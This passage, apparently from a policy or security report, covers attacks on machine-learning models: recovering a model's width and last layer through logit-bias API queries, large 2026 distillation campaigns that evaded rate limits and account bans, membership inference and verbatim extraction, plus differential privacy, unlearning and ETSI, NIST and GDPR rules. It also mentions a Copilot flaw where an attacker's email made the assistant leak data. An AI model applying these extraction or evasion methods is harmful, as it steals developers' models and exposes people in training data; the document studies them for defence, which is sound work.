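| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | 1, −2 | −3 | 1 | −7 |

The attacker sees only the three answers. From the scores for A and B, they can work out that answer 3 equals twice answer 1 minus answer 2. The same formula gives the correct scores for C, D and E, which would be very unlikely if the answers were unrelated. Every further answer will also be a combination of the first two, so the width is two. If the width were three, the third answer would almost certainly not have been a combination of the first two, but the fourth would have been a combination of the first three.

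With a real model, the attacker collects slightly more answers than the model's width and counts how many are independent. Because of rounding errors, no answer is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker looks for the point where the unexplained part suddenly becomes tiny. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose widths they knew. In five cases, their count was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, they counted 757 because the model effectively uses only that many of its 768 dimensions.

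The answers also reveal most of the last layer. Answers 1 and 2, placed side by side, equal the layer's secret weights multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table. The attacker learns everything about the layer except this table, which can't be determined from the answers because the rest of the model could compensate for any change to it.

### Costs and repairs

No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned every score. OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could add a large bias to four tokens, which lifted them into the top five alongside the token the model originally ranked first, and then calculate how far each one's unbiased score was below that token's. At four tokens per query, getting every score for a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries, although an attacker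 who wants only the model's width can use a small part of the vocabulary.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
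| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One option, forbidding customers to use the bias and see log-probabilities in the same query, makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding log-probabilities altogether doesn't stop it, since an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. Replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens would stop the attack but would also prevent some legitimate uses.

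The attack recovers only a model's last layer, a small part of the whole. In the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's open model LLaMA, which has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, that layer has 131 million weights, just under 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the other layers and no immediate practical consequence of knowing this one. The episode is still a good example of a repair that worked because it addressed the cause. In *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude from it that the design of the interface directly determines how confidential a model is.

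### How good an imitation can be

An attacker can copy a model using only the answers its API normally returns. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers copied commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search by meaning. Renting the hardware to train the copies cost less than $300. Cohere's model was easier to copy than OpenAI's, probably because it was built from a well-known open model that the researchers could also start from. Cohere had revealed this connection by publishing its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

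A general assistant is harder to copy than an embedding model, which does one narrow job. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that imitation models mostly picked up the original's style and seldom its knowledge or ability, and they think this limits the threat to the most advanced models. That conclusion may be out of date, because someone copying a model can now collect worked reasoning and completed programming tasks instead of chat replies, and can have the stronger model grade a weaker model's attempts, which gives the weaker one more than style to learn from.

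### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers.

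The prompts were mostly about programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek used its accounts to ask Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to grade answers against a scoring guide. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a letter to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models "through new, obfuscated methods".

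Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the US House Foreign Affairs Committee responded on 22 April by advancing a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require assessments of such campaigns and a public list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum on the subject. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he promised to share intelligence with American developers and help them build defences. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten any Chinese laboratory.

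In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a formal cybersecurity advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the companies that Anthropic had named, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They also wrote that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

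None of the three companies that Anthropic accused had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that American developers also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. In July, it had said that many American developers had distilled Chinese models.

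Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Anthropic said it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies, but it did not publish the records. It also has an interest in the outcome, and used the same announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports. The agencies may have their own intelligence, though they probably also relied on what the companies told them. It seems likely that the campaigns took place, but it is much less certain how much they contributed to the resulting models. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek was less than 1% of the total, which doesn't by itself suggest that the company was built on copying Claude.

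Later events offer some indirect evidence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a restriction Anthropic introduced in October to stop users from editing a conversation's history, a method of extracting the model's reasoning. In late November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter blocks at OpenAI and Anthropic were helping delay Chinese releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. If so, the answers were very useful to the Chinese companies. But new American limits on those companies' use of overseas data centres took effect the same month, and nobody has separated the two effects.

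### What the clauses cover

ETSI has three provisions that bear directly on copying, and they divide the problem rather unevenly.

| ETSI provision | Stolen weight file | Weights recovered by querying | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-4.2: protect confidential weights proportionately (required) | Applies, but sets no level | Arguably applies | Doesn't apply |
| 5.2.2-2: control attacks through an API, for example with rate limits (required) | Doesn't apply | Applies | Applies if training on answers counts as an attack |
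| 5.2.5-4: check that outputs don't let users reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model (recommended) | Doesn't apply | Applies | Doubtful |

The recommendation on outputs is the most useful of the three against parameter recovery, because developers can test whether they meet it. They can run the counting procedure on their own API and see whether the result matches the secret width, which costs roughly one dollar to a few hundred dollars at 2024 prices. Oddly, ETSI only recommends this check, but it requires controls and gives a rate limit as its only example of them.

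The same provision hardly applies to imitation. A model's weights and width are non-public aspects, but customers pay to see how it answers questions. Inspecting individual outputs could not ensure that they are useless for training another model without also making them useless to customers. ETSI's provision on analysing threats doesn't mention copying among its examples either.

The NIST taxonomy lists model extraction as NISTAML.031, under privacy compromises, because it uses privacy as the heading for everything an attacker might learn. But a company's weights aren't personal data, and an organisation that sorts incidents by these headings could send a report of copying to its data protection officer. The taxonomy also includes model extraction only in its index for predictive AI. Its index for generative AI has entries for extracting prompts and data but none for extracting the model,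 so a developer reporting a campaign like those against Claude would have to use the identifier meant for systems such as the fraud detector.

### Rate limits against 24,000 accounts

A rate limit caps how many queries an account can send in a given time. It can work very well against an attacker with a single account. Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's ada took up to 20 million queries, which would take one account almost 55 years at 1,000 a day. A rate limit is useless for protecting the three-feature fraud detector, because it would have to be set at three queries.

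The campaigns against Claude are a harder test for request limits. They made 16.5 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, or about 700 per account. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account, all three campaigns could have finished within a day. To stretch them over a year, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to two requests a day, and hardly anyone would pay for that. Some accounts surely sent far more than the average, and a limit would have slowed those, but the operators could have opened more accounts.

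Closing accounts has a similar weakness. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the ones it banned, and that a single reseller had run more than 20,000 accounts at once.

A single query may not reveal an attempt to copy a model. One example Anthropic published, which approximates the prompts it had seen, is a request for a data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. An ordinary user could send the same request. The company says it recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such prompts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and timing. A developer can see such a pattern only by comparing accounts, and enforcing a limit on each account doesn't require that comparison.

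Comparison produces false alarms. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copyists, and a detector that catches 90% of the copyists and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 21,600 copyists and 99,760 honest customers, so more than four in five of the flagged accounts are innocent. Looking at groups of accounts rather than individual ones should improve these figures, because honest customers' accounts seldom share a credit card with hundreds of others. The resellers try to evade this check by mixing the copyists' requests with those of unrelated customers.

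No single developer sees all the requests. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and cloud platforms, switch automatically when one blocks them, and check the answers for signs that a developer has started to degrade them. Anthropic now shares technical indicators of these campaigns with other laboratories and cloud providers.

All of this monitoring reduces privacy. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting suspicious queries, but pointed out that an attacker could pose as many different customers, and that a developer could prevent this only by pooling everybody's queries. A bank that sends its customers' complaints to a language model may not want the developer to keep and compare them for this purpose.

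A rate limit is worth having because it costs little and forces anyone copying a model to spend money on accounts. But an assessor should at least ask whether the limit applies to each verified customer or only to each account, and whether anyone looks for coordination between accounts. ETSI recommends that operators analyse their logs for anomalies and security breaches, but it doesn't connect this with copying.

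### A security breach, a broken contract or competition

Fortune (2026) responded to Anthropic's accusations by asking where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Both sides accept that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic says that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, and the American agencies call the technique useful. Anthropic and the agencies object to how the Chinese companies obtained and used the answers.

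If copying is a security breach, a framework should treat it like any other intrusion, with duties to prevent, detect and report it. Stealing a weight file is clearly a breach, and so is recovering weights or a secret width through an API, because the attacker learns something the developer withheld from every customer. Imitation is different because the developer sends each answer deliberately. A copyist who uses a false identity or gets around a regional block does commit a breach, but it occurs when the account is opened, regardless of what the account is used for.

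If copying is a breach of contract, the developer's remedies are to close the account and sue. Anthropic and the agencies both rely on terms of use. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that obtains a collection of Claude's answers from a reseller may have agreed to nothing. An American court order may also be of little use against a company in Hangzhou. On this view, a framework only needs to make sure that developers keep logs good enough to serve as evidence.

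Some imitation is arguably lawful competition. Trade-secret law in the United States and the EU generally lets a buyer take a product apart to learn how it works, unless a contract forbids it. Suppose the processor raises its prices, and 1,000 merchants who have each kept the fraud detector's verdicts on 1,000 real payments pool them to train their own detector. Normal use of the service would have given them a million labelled examples. A cybersecurity standard that required the processor to prevent this would protect the processor's market share more than anyone's security.

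Anthropic's strongest reply is that copies are dangerous whatever their legal status, because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to develop biological weapons. This concern is serious, but Anthropic stated it as an expectation and published no tests of the copies. It is also a reason to regulate what any powerful model may be released to do, including one trained without copying another model.

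A framework would do best to define its duties by what the attacker does. It could require a stated level of protection for weights, tests for parameter recovery and checks on who opens accounts, and leave the use of honestly obtained answers to contracts and courts. The agencies' advisory instead treats all copying through answers as an attack, which is understandable in a document about fraudulent access but would be a poor basis for a general standard.

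The fraud detector is an exception, because copying it weakens its security even if whoever copied it broke no rule. An attacker can use the copy as the substitute model in a transfer attack. The processor therefore has a security reason to return a plain yes or no to merchants who don't need the probability. A merchant could still find where approvals turn into refusals, but doing so would take many more than four queries.

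## Personal data that can be recovered from a trained model

An attacker who can query a model or has its weights may learn about the people whose records were used to train it. Large language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, but researchers can seldom tell whether an ordinary document was in that data. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about one person, but developers often choose settings too loose to give much protection. Cybersecurity standards mostly call for companies to consider these attacks, while European data-protection authorities examine whether the model still contains personal data.

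### Memorisation and the attacks that exploit it

Memorisation is a property of a model, whether or not an attacker can exploit it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the encoding of specific training sequences in the weights, so that the model gives those sequences a very high probability. The three-feature fraud detector can't memorise much because its four weights can't store millions of payments, but a network with more weights than training records has plenty of room to memorise them.

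Some memorisation may be unavoidable in an accurate model. The NIST (2025) taxonomy cites a theoretical result that a model must memorise training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy. Rare cases are the main reason. If only one patient in the data has a certain disease, the model can learn about it only from that patient's record.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
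| Membership inference | Whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data | An insurer with a man's blood results finds out that a clinic used them to train its model |
| Property inference | A fact about the dataset as a whole | A competitor learns what share of a hospital's patients have diabetes |
| Reconstruction | The content of a record, exactly or roughly | Somebody who holds the weights recovers a patient's scan |
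| Verbatim extraction | A passage of training text, word for word | A chatbot completes a letter with a patient's real address |

Attackers can reconstruct personal data from published statistics, without a learned model. Suppose a hospital reports that its 20 trial patients have an average age of 50, and that the average rose to 51 when another patient joined. The new patient's age is 21 × 51 − 20 × 50 = 71. The US Census Bureau studied this problem on a far larger scale, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Attackers usually need more access to reconstruct data from a neural network. One method that NIST describes recovers a training record only if the attacker has all the other records.

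### How a membership test works

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it learns from, so a low loss on a record is some evidence that the model was trained on it. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a customer makes a legitimate payment to a clinic, and a fraud detector gives it a 98% chance of being legitimate. The loss is about 0.02, so an attacker who treats any record with a loss below 0.05 as training data would conclude that the model was trained on this payment.

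A fixed threshold works badly because an easy record, such as a supermarket purchase, may score 99.9% whether or not it was in the detector's training data. Stronger attacks therefore use reference models, which the attacker trains on similar data, some with the record and some without it. If the clinic payment's loss is around 0.02 in the first group and around 0.10 in the second, a loss of 0.03 in the real detector suggests that the payment was in its training data. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, makes this comparison with a statistical test.

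Researchers often summarise a membership-inference test by its AUC, the chance that a random member of the training data gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC can mislead because an attacker needs confidence about particular people. Suppose someone tests a million cardholders, of whom 10,000 are in the training data. A test that catches half the members and wrongly flags 10% of everybody else will flag 5,000 people correctly and 99,000 wrongly. A test that catches only 2% of members but wrongly flags 0.01% of everybody else will flag 200 correctly and 99 wrongly. About two in three of its flags are right, although its AUC may be barely above 0.5. Studies therefore also report the true-positive rate (the share of members caught) at a low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

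### Weak signals from language models

Several early studies of language models reported good results because they compared old documents from the training data with new ones outside it. A test could succeed by recognising the newer topics. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups for wording and, where possible, for date and quality, then ran 18 attacks on the open OLMo 2 models. The best average AUC was 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups moved AUCs by up to 0.42, which is more than most attacks' margin over guessing.

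Better attacks improve membership inference only modestly. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to run the LiRA attack properly. Under typical conditions, with each example seen once, the AUC stayed below 0.7. When they trained a small model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

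*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) probably reports the cleanest experiment so far. The researchers repeated an official training stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The Allen Institute for AI had already published a run with the same data in the same order, minus the insertions, which gave them a reference model no real attacker would have. Even with that model, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the basic test detected only 3.8% of new documents inserted once, and a refined score detected 8.8%. Attacks without any reference model did little better than guessing.

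It is hard to tell whether a document was in the training data, partly because training also raises the probability a model assigns to documents that were left out. In the same experiment, scientific papers that the researchers had left out rose in probability, and by more than the extra rise that came from inserting a paper. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports a similar explanation from earlier work, which attributed weak results to huge datasets that a model goes through about once, and to near-duplicates that make training documents hard to distinguish from others.

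Repeated documents are easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers up to 32 times, and the test began to detect most of them somewhere between four and eight copies. Collections are also much easier to detect than single documents. With their ideal reference model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in training, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. A publisher with a large catalogue might be able to supply that many pairs, but a patient with one file could not.

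Fine-tuned models leak more of their training data than pretrained models, probably because the datasets are small and developers train on them several times. An attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reached an average AUC of 0.83, and on one dataset it identified 19.8% of the texts used for fine-tuning at a false-positive rate of 1%. For a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' letters, this result is more relevant than those for pretraining.

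### Why extraction can still succeed

A model can reproduce a few training documents word for word even if membership tests work poorly on the average document. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect an example and how easily they could extract it. A membership test has to distinguish a document from similar ones that were not used in training. Extraction only requires the model to give one passage a high probability, which often happens because the passage appeared many times in the training data.

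The usual experiment gives the model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. The chance that it does so exactly is the product of the probabilities of each token:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀ for a 50-token ending.

Cooper and colleagues found a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that the 13-billion-weight version of Meta's first Llama model completes verbatim 14% of the time. To do that over 50 tokens, the model must give each correct token an average probability of about 96%. If each had a 50% chance, the probability of completing the passage would be about one in a quadrillion, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

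Many tests check only the model's single most likely continuation. In the Gatsby example, that continuation differed slightly from the book, so such a test would have recorded no leak. Three nearly identical versions have a combined probability of 36%. For the largest OLMo 2 model, allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%. Cooper and colleagues counted a sequence as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. At that threshold, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing the sequence at least once.

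Commercial models can leak long passages of their training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting nearly exact passages from several models and, in a few cases, whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that earlier studies overcounted leaks of personal details. They tested multilingual models in 32 languages by giving them the text that preceded an email address or phone number. The largest model completed about 1% of the email addresses, but the prompt already implied an average of 90% of each recovered address, usually through the person's name. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. Without such hints, recovery fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that researchers had mistaken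 guessing for memory, but weaker evidence about today's models, because the largest model tested had only 13 billion weights.

### Differential privacy as a limit on any attacker

Tests can show only that known attacks fail. Differential privacy instead limits every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Its idea is that training should give nearly the same result whether or not a particular person's data is included. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, D a dataset that includes the person, and D′ the same dataset without them. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

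Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how far the probabilities can differ, and a smaller value means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. As *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, points out, the guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. The attacker examines the finished model and answers "member" or "non-member". Let S be all the models for which the answer would be "member". If the person's data was in training, the probability of landing in S is the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR). If it wasn't, that probability is the false-positive rate (FPR). Therefore

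TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a δ of 0.00001, the limits are as follows.

| ε | Calculation | Most members an attacker can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 × 0.001 + 0.00001 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.718 × 0.001 + 0.00001 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.389 × 0.001 + 0.00001 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6 × 0.001 + 0.00001 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 × 0.001 + 0.00001 | 298%, so no limit |

At ε = 1, an attacker does less than three times as well as someone guessing at random. At ε = 8, the formula allows a perfect attack. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it provides no practical protection because it rules out only true-positive rates above 99.97%.

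Differentially private training usually caps each record's influence and adds random noise. In the fraud detector, the honest €900 holiday payment lowered the weight on the amount from 0.40 to 0.31, because large inputs cause large updates. If the processor caps the size of each payment's correction at 1 before multiplying by the learning rate, the same payment lowers the weight only to 0.39. The processor then sums the capped corrections from, say, 1,000 payments and adds noise about as large as the cap. This noise is enough to hide one payment's contribution but not a pattern common to hundreds of payments.

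Differential privacy covers only the training data, so it doesn't prevent anyone from copying the model. NIST notes negative results in using it against property inference, in which an attacker learns overall characteristics of the training set. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about a person that the model could have learned from other people's data. If a model learns that a certain blood pattern indicates a disease, it can be used to infer the disease in anyone with that pattern, including people whose data was not used in training.

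### The cost in accuracy, and why a large epsilon may still help

The noise added for differential privacy distorts statistics about small groups the most. To publish a count with ε = 1, a hospital can add noise that typically shifts the result by about 1, which is a 5% error in a count of 20 patients but negligible in a count of 20 million. At ε = 0.1, the typical error is 10, or half of the smaller count. Training a model with differential privacy has the same problem with rare diseases, and each update adds to the privacy loss.

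Differentially private training still makes language models perform much worse. Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, in September 2025 with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. By Google's own comparison, it performed about as well as ordinary models from some five years earlier. Simple models lose much less performance. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for NIST, wrote that private training works best with simple models and very large datasets, where it can roughly match ordinary training.

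Developers therefore tend to choose a large ε. The Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release, and e^19.61 is about 330 million, so the formal guarantee rules out very little leakage. The noise can still protect people, because the guarantee covers the worst case, in which an attacker may know every other record and targets the most exposed person. The calculated limit is also often looser than necessary, so the real leakage may be much smaller than the stated ε allows. Capping each record's influence makes memorisation harder whatever the stated ε.

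An audit can give some idea of the real leakage. The developer puts artificial records, called canaries, into the training data and attacks the model to find them. If the attack identifies 2% of the canaries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, rearranging the formula gives ε ≥ ln((0.02 − 0.00001) / 0.001), or about 3. If the developer had promised an ε of 1, there is a mistake in the software or the proof. If the promise was 8, the result is encouraging, but a better attack might still find more. A large ε with a good audit is useful evidence about known attacks, but it shouldn't be presented as a guarantee.

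### Checking a supplier's claim

A company that buys a "differentially private" product needs to know what that term covers. NIST's Special Publication 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025) offers voluntary guidance on this. It gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines arrange what a buyer should examine as a pyramid, with epsilon at the top and the choice of what counts as one person's data just below it. The lower levels cover the algorithms and their correctness, then access control and how the organisation collects data. Access control matters because differential privacy does not protect the original records from theft.

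The "unit of privacy", which defines what counts as one person's data, can matter more than ε. Suppose a hospital's supplier promises ε = 1 for each visit. For a patient with eight visits, the guarantee across all eight records may be as weak as ε = 8, which the table above shows is almost worthless. A guarantee for each patient reduces accuracy more, but it protects what patients care about.

Privacy loss also adds up across repeated releases. Ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each give a total of at most 1. If the payment processor retrains its fraud detector every month on overlapping data with ε = 1, the simple sum for a year is 12. More careful accounting can lower that total, but a supplier who quotes only the monthly figure leaves out the loss from the other eleven releases.

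How small delta must be also depends on the size of the dataset. A procedure that publishes each person's full record with a probability of 0.00001 satisfies the definition with δ = 0.00001. For a hospital with 50,000 patients, it would publish an average of 0.5 full records per release. The Near and Darais draft recommends variants of differential privacy that exclude such failures.

The same draft describes an ε of up to 1 as strong protection in most cases and calls the range from 1 to 20 unclear. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final version, told NIST's news service that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy and usefulness. That is fair, but while the guidelines help buyers ask better questions, they don't provide a threshold to write into a contract. The draft presents the guidelines as a first step towards a standard that would make certification possible.

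### Removing one person's data

When a company deletes someone's record from its database at their request, the weights of a model already trained on that record do not change. Machine unlearning tries to remove the record's influence from the model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the record, either from scratch or from a copy saved before the model was trained on it. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights, which takes less computation but, according to NIST, gives weaker privacy guarantees.

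Approximate unlearning is hard to verify. A company could run a membership test afterwards and report that it found nothing, but for a document that appeared only once in the training data, the test would probably have found nothing before unlearning either. Unlearning can even expose the person who asked for it, because the old and new models differ by one record and anyone who has both can compare them. This is close to the ideal comparison that Banaei and colleagues had in their experiment. Unlearning also does not change copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

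Unlearning is a reasonable way to handle one person's erasure request, but it is a poor substitute for limiting memorisation during training. Training with differential privacy and a small ε produces much the same model whether or not that person's data is included, so there is less to remove. It is less clear whether a regulator would accept this in place of erasure.

### A security standard and a data-protection opinion

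The ETSI baseline requires a company to analyse threats, but only recommends ("should") that the analysis address model inversion and membership inference. It also recommends checking outputs for reverse engineering of the training data as well as the model. A company can therefore conform without running any membership tests, provided it has analysed its threats in some other way. The standard mentions neither differential privacy nor unlearning.

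Two of ETSI's binding provisions could apply more widely than perhaps intended. One requires Data Custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. The other says that non-public training data "shall only be present" in the training and development environments. If a model has memorised patients' letters, installing it on a public server arguably puts those letters there too. ETSI doesn't draw that conclusion, nor would an assessor who looks for database files.

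The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, but not anonymous information. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024). A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for any person in the training data: that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model, and that queries could produce it, deliberately or by accident. Both are judged against all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

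The "any person" standard is demanding because an attack with an AUC of 0.52 across a million people could still identify ten of them with near certainty. Differential privacy fits the wording better than average test results do because it also covers the most exposed person. The EDPB names it as an example of an effective technique but does not set a value for ε or a numerical threshold for "insignificant".

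The opinion treats testing more carefully than most security documents do. It lists membership inference, reconstruction and regurgitation of training data as attacks to test for, and adds that passing is evidence only that the model resists the attacks tried. A model open to the public may need tougher tests than one that only employees can use. Authorities should also check the company's records, including the ratio of training data to weights. If those records aren't enough for an authority to confirm that the model is anonymous, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

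Unlike the ETSI baseline, the opinion also cites research papers directly. Its footnotes include the NIST taxonomy, studies of extraction from language models and a paper arguing that membership tests can't prove what a model was trained on. This may be because a security manager can accept some risk on the company's behalf, while a data-protection authority has to judge what an outsider could do.

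### A hospital that leaks no file

Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of the 2,000 patients of its HIV clinic. The model uses a person's age and routine blood results to estimate how well a treatment will work, and the hospital puts it on a public website for other doctors. Everyone in the training data was a patient of that clinic, so anyone who can establish that a particular person's record was in the data learns that person's diagnosis. This can be done with queries that look ordinary in the logs, without a break-in and without any record leaving the server.

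Suppose an insurer runs a membership test on the blood results of 10,000 applicants, 20 of whom attended the clinic. The test catches 20% of the patients at a false-positive rate of 1%, about as well as the best result for fine-tuned language models above. It flags 4 of the 20 patients and about 100 other applicants. This makes it a very poor way to find patients, but the insurer still wrongly suspects those 100 people.

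However, if a relative has seen one man's results and already thinks it equally likely that he was or wasn't a patient, a positive result can make the relative 95% sure that he was. Such a result is 20 times as likely for a patient as for anyone else, so it moves the odds from 1:1 to 20:1. If the hospital had trained the model with ε = 1 for each patient, a positive result could have been at most about 2.7 times as likely, and the relative's confidence could have risen from 50% to at most 73%. With ε = 8, the guarantee would have made no practical difference.

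Under the ETSI baseline, the hospital is Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian. It could conform by analysing its threats and judging this one acceptable, unless an assessor relied on the provision about sensitive data. Under the GDPR, it would struggle to call the model anonymous, since a 95% inference about one patient is hardly insignificant. Opinion 28/2024 doesn't settle the consequences, because it leaves aside the stricter rules for health data. Medical-device rules may add further duties.

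The hospital could reduce the risk in several ways. It could return "likely" or "unlikely" instead of a probability, though some attacks need only the label. It could restrict the website to doctors whose identity it has checked, so fewer people could try an attack. Training with ε = 1 would be the strongest protection, but with only 2,000 patients in the dataset, the model might become too inaccurate to use in treatment.

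Training on a broader group of patients could also change what membership reveals. If the treatment model can be trained on 200,000 patients from all departments, most of them without HIV, then being in the data shows only that someone once went to hospital. If training on such a broad group is medically impossible, the model should stay inside the clinic, where staff already know who the patients are.

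## Where conventional security controls fit learned models and where they do not

NIST expects most ordinary security controls to work for AI. At a public workshop in January 2026, its staff presented the controls for AI systems as "largely" similar to those for any type of software, according to the slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026). Critics reply that conventional security depends on four premises:

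1. A flaw has a location, such as a line of code, that somebody can find and name.
2. A patch removes the flaw and leaves the rest of the program as it was.
3. A boundary separates trusted users from everybody else, and the owner can guard it.
4. A test gives the same result when somebody repeats it.

These premises describe a web server well but the fraud detector rather badly. A control may still do part of its job when its premise is only partly true. Every learned model also runs inside ordinary software. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* argues for reusing the SP 800-53 catalogue because an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the infrastructure beneath it, and because many organisations already have the catalogue's controls in place.

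### Naming and scoring a flaw

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives product flaws public numbers so that companies can check whether they run an affected version. This also works for some attacks on AI products. In 2025, Microsoft issued CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in its office assistant, 365 Copilot, that let an attacker's email make the assistant leak a user's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, but the number covers only that leak, and the underlying model can still confuse data with instructions. For the fraud detector, the processor would need either a new number for every kind of theft it misses or a single number that stays open for as long as the model is in use.

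Severity scores are harder to apply. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. Suppose a merchant with an API account finds a way to disguise stolen-card payments. In version 3.1, which is still common, the score for such an attack over a network is

score = 8.22 × 0.85 × complexity × 0.62 × 0.85 + 6.42 × integrity loss,

rounded up to one decimal. The fixed numbers in the first part mean that the attacker works remotely, has an ordinary account and needs no help from a victim. Complexity is 0.77 if the attack is simple and 0.44 if it is complex. Integrity loss is 0.56 if high and 0.22 if low.

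| | Simple attack | Complex attack |
|---|---|---|
| High integrity loss | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Low integrity loss | 4.3 | 3.1 |

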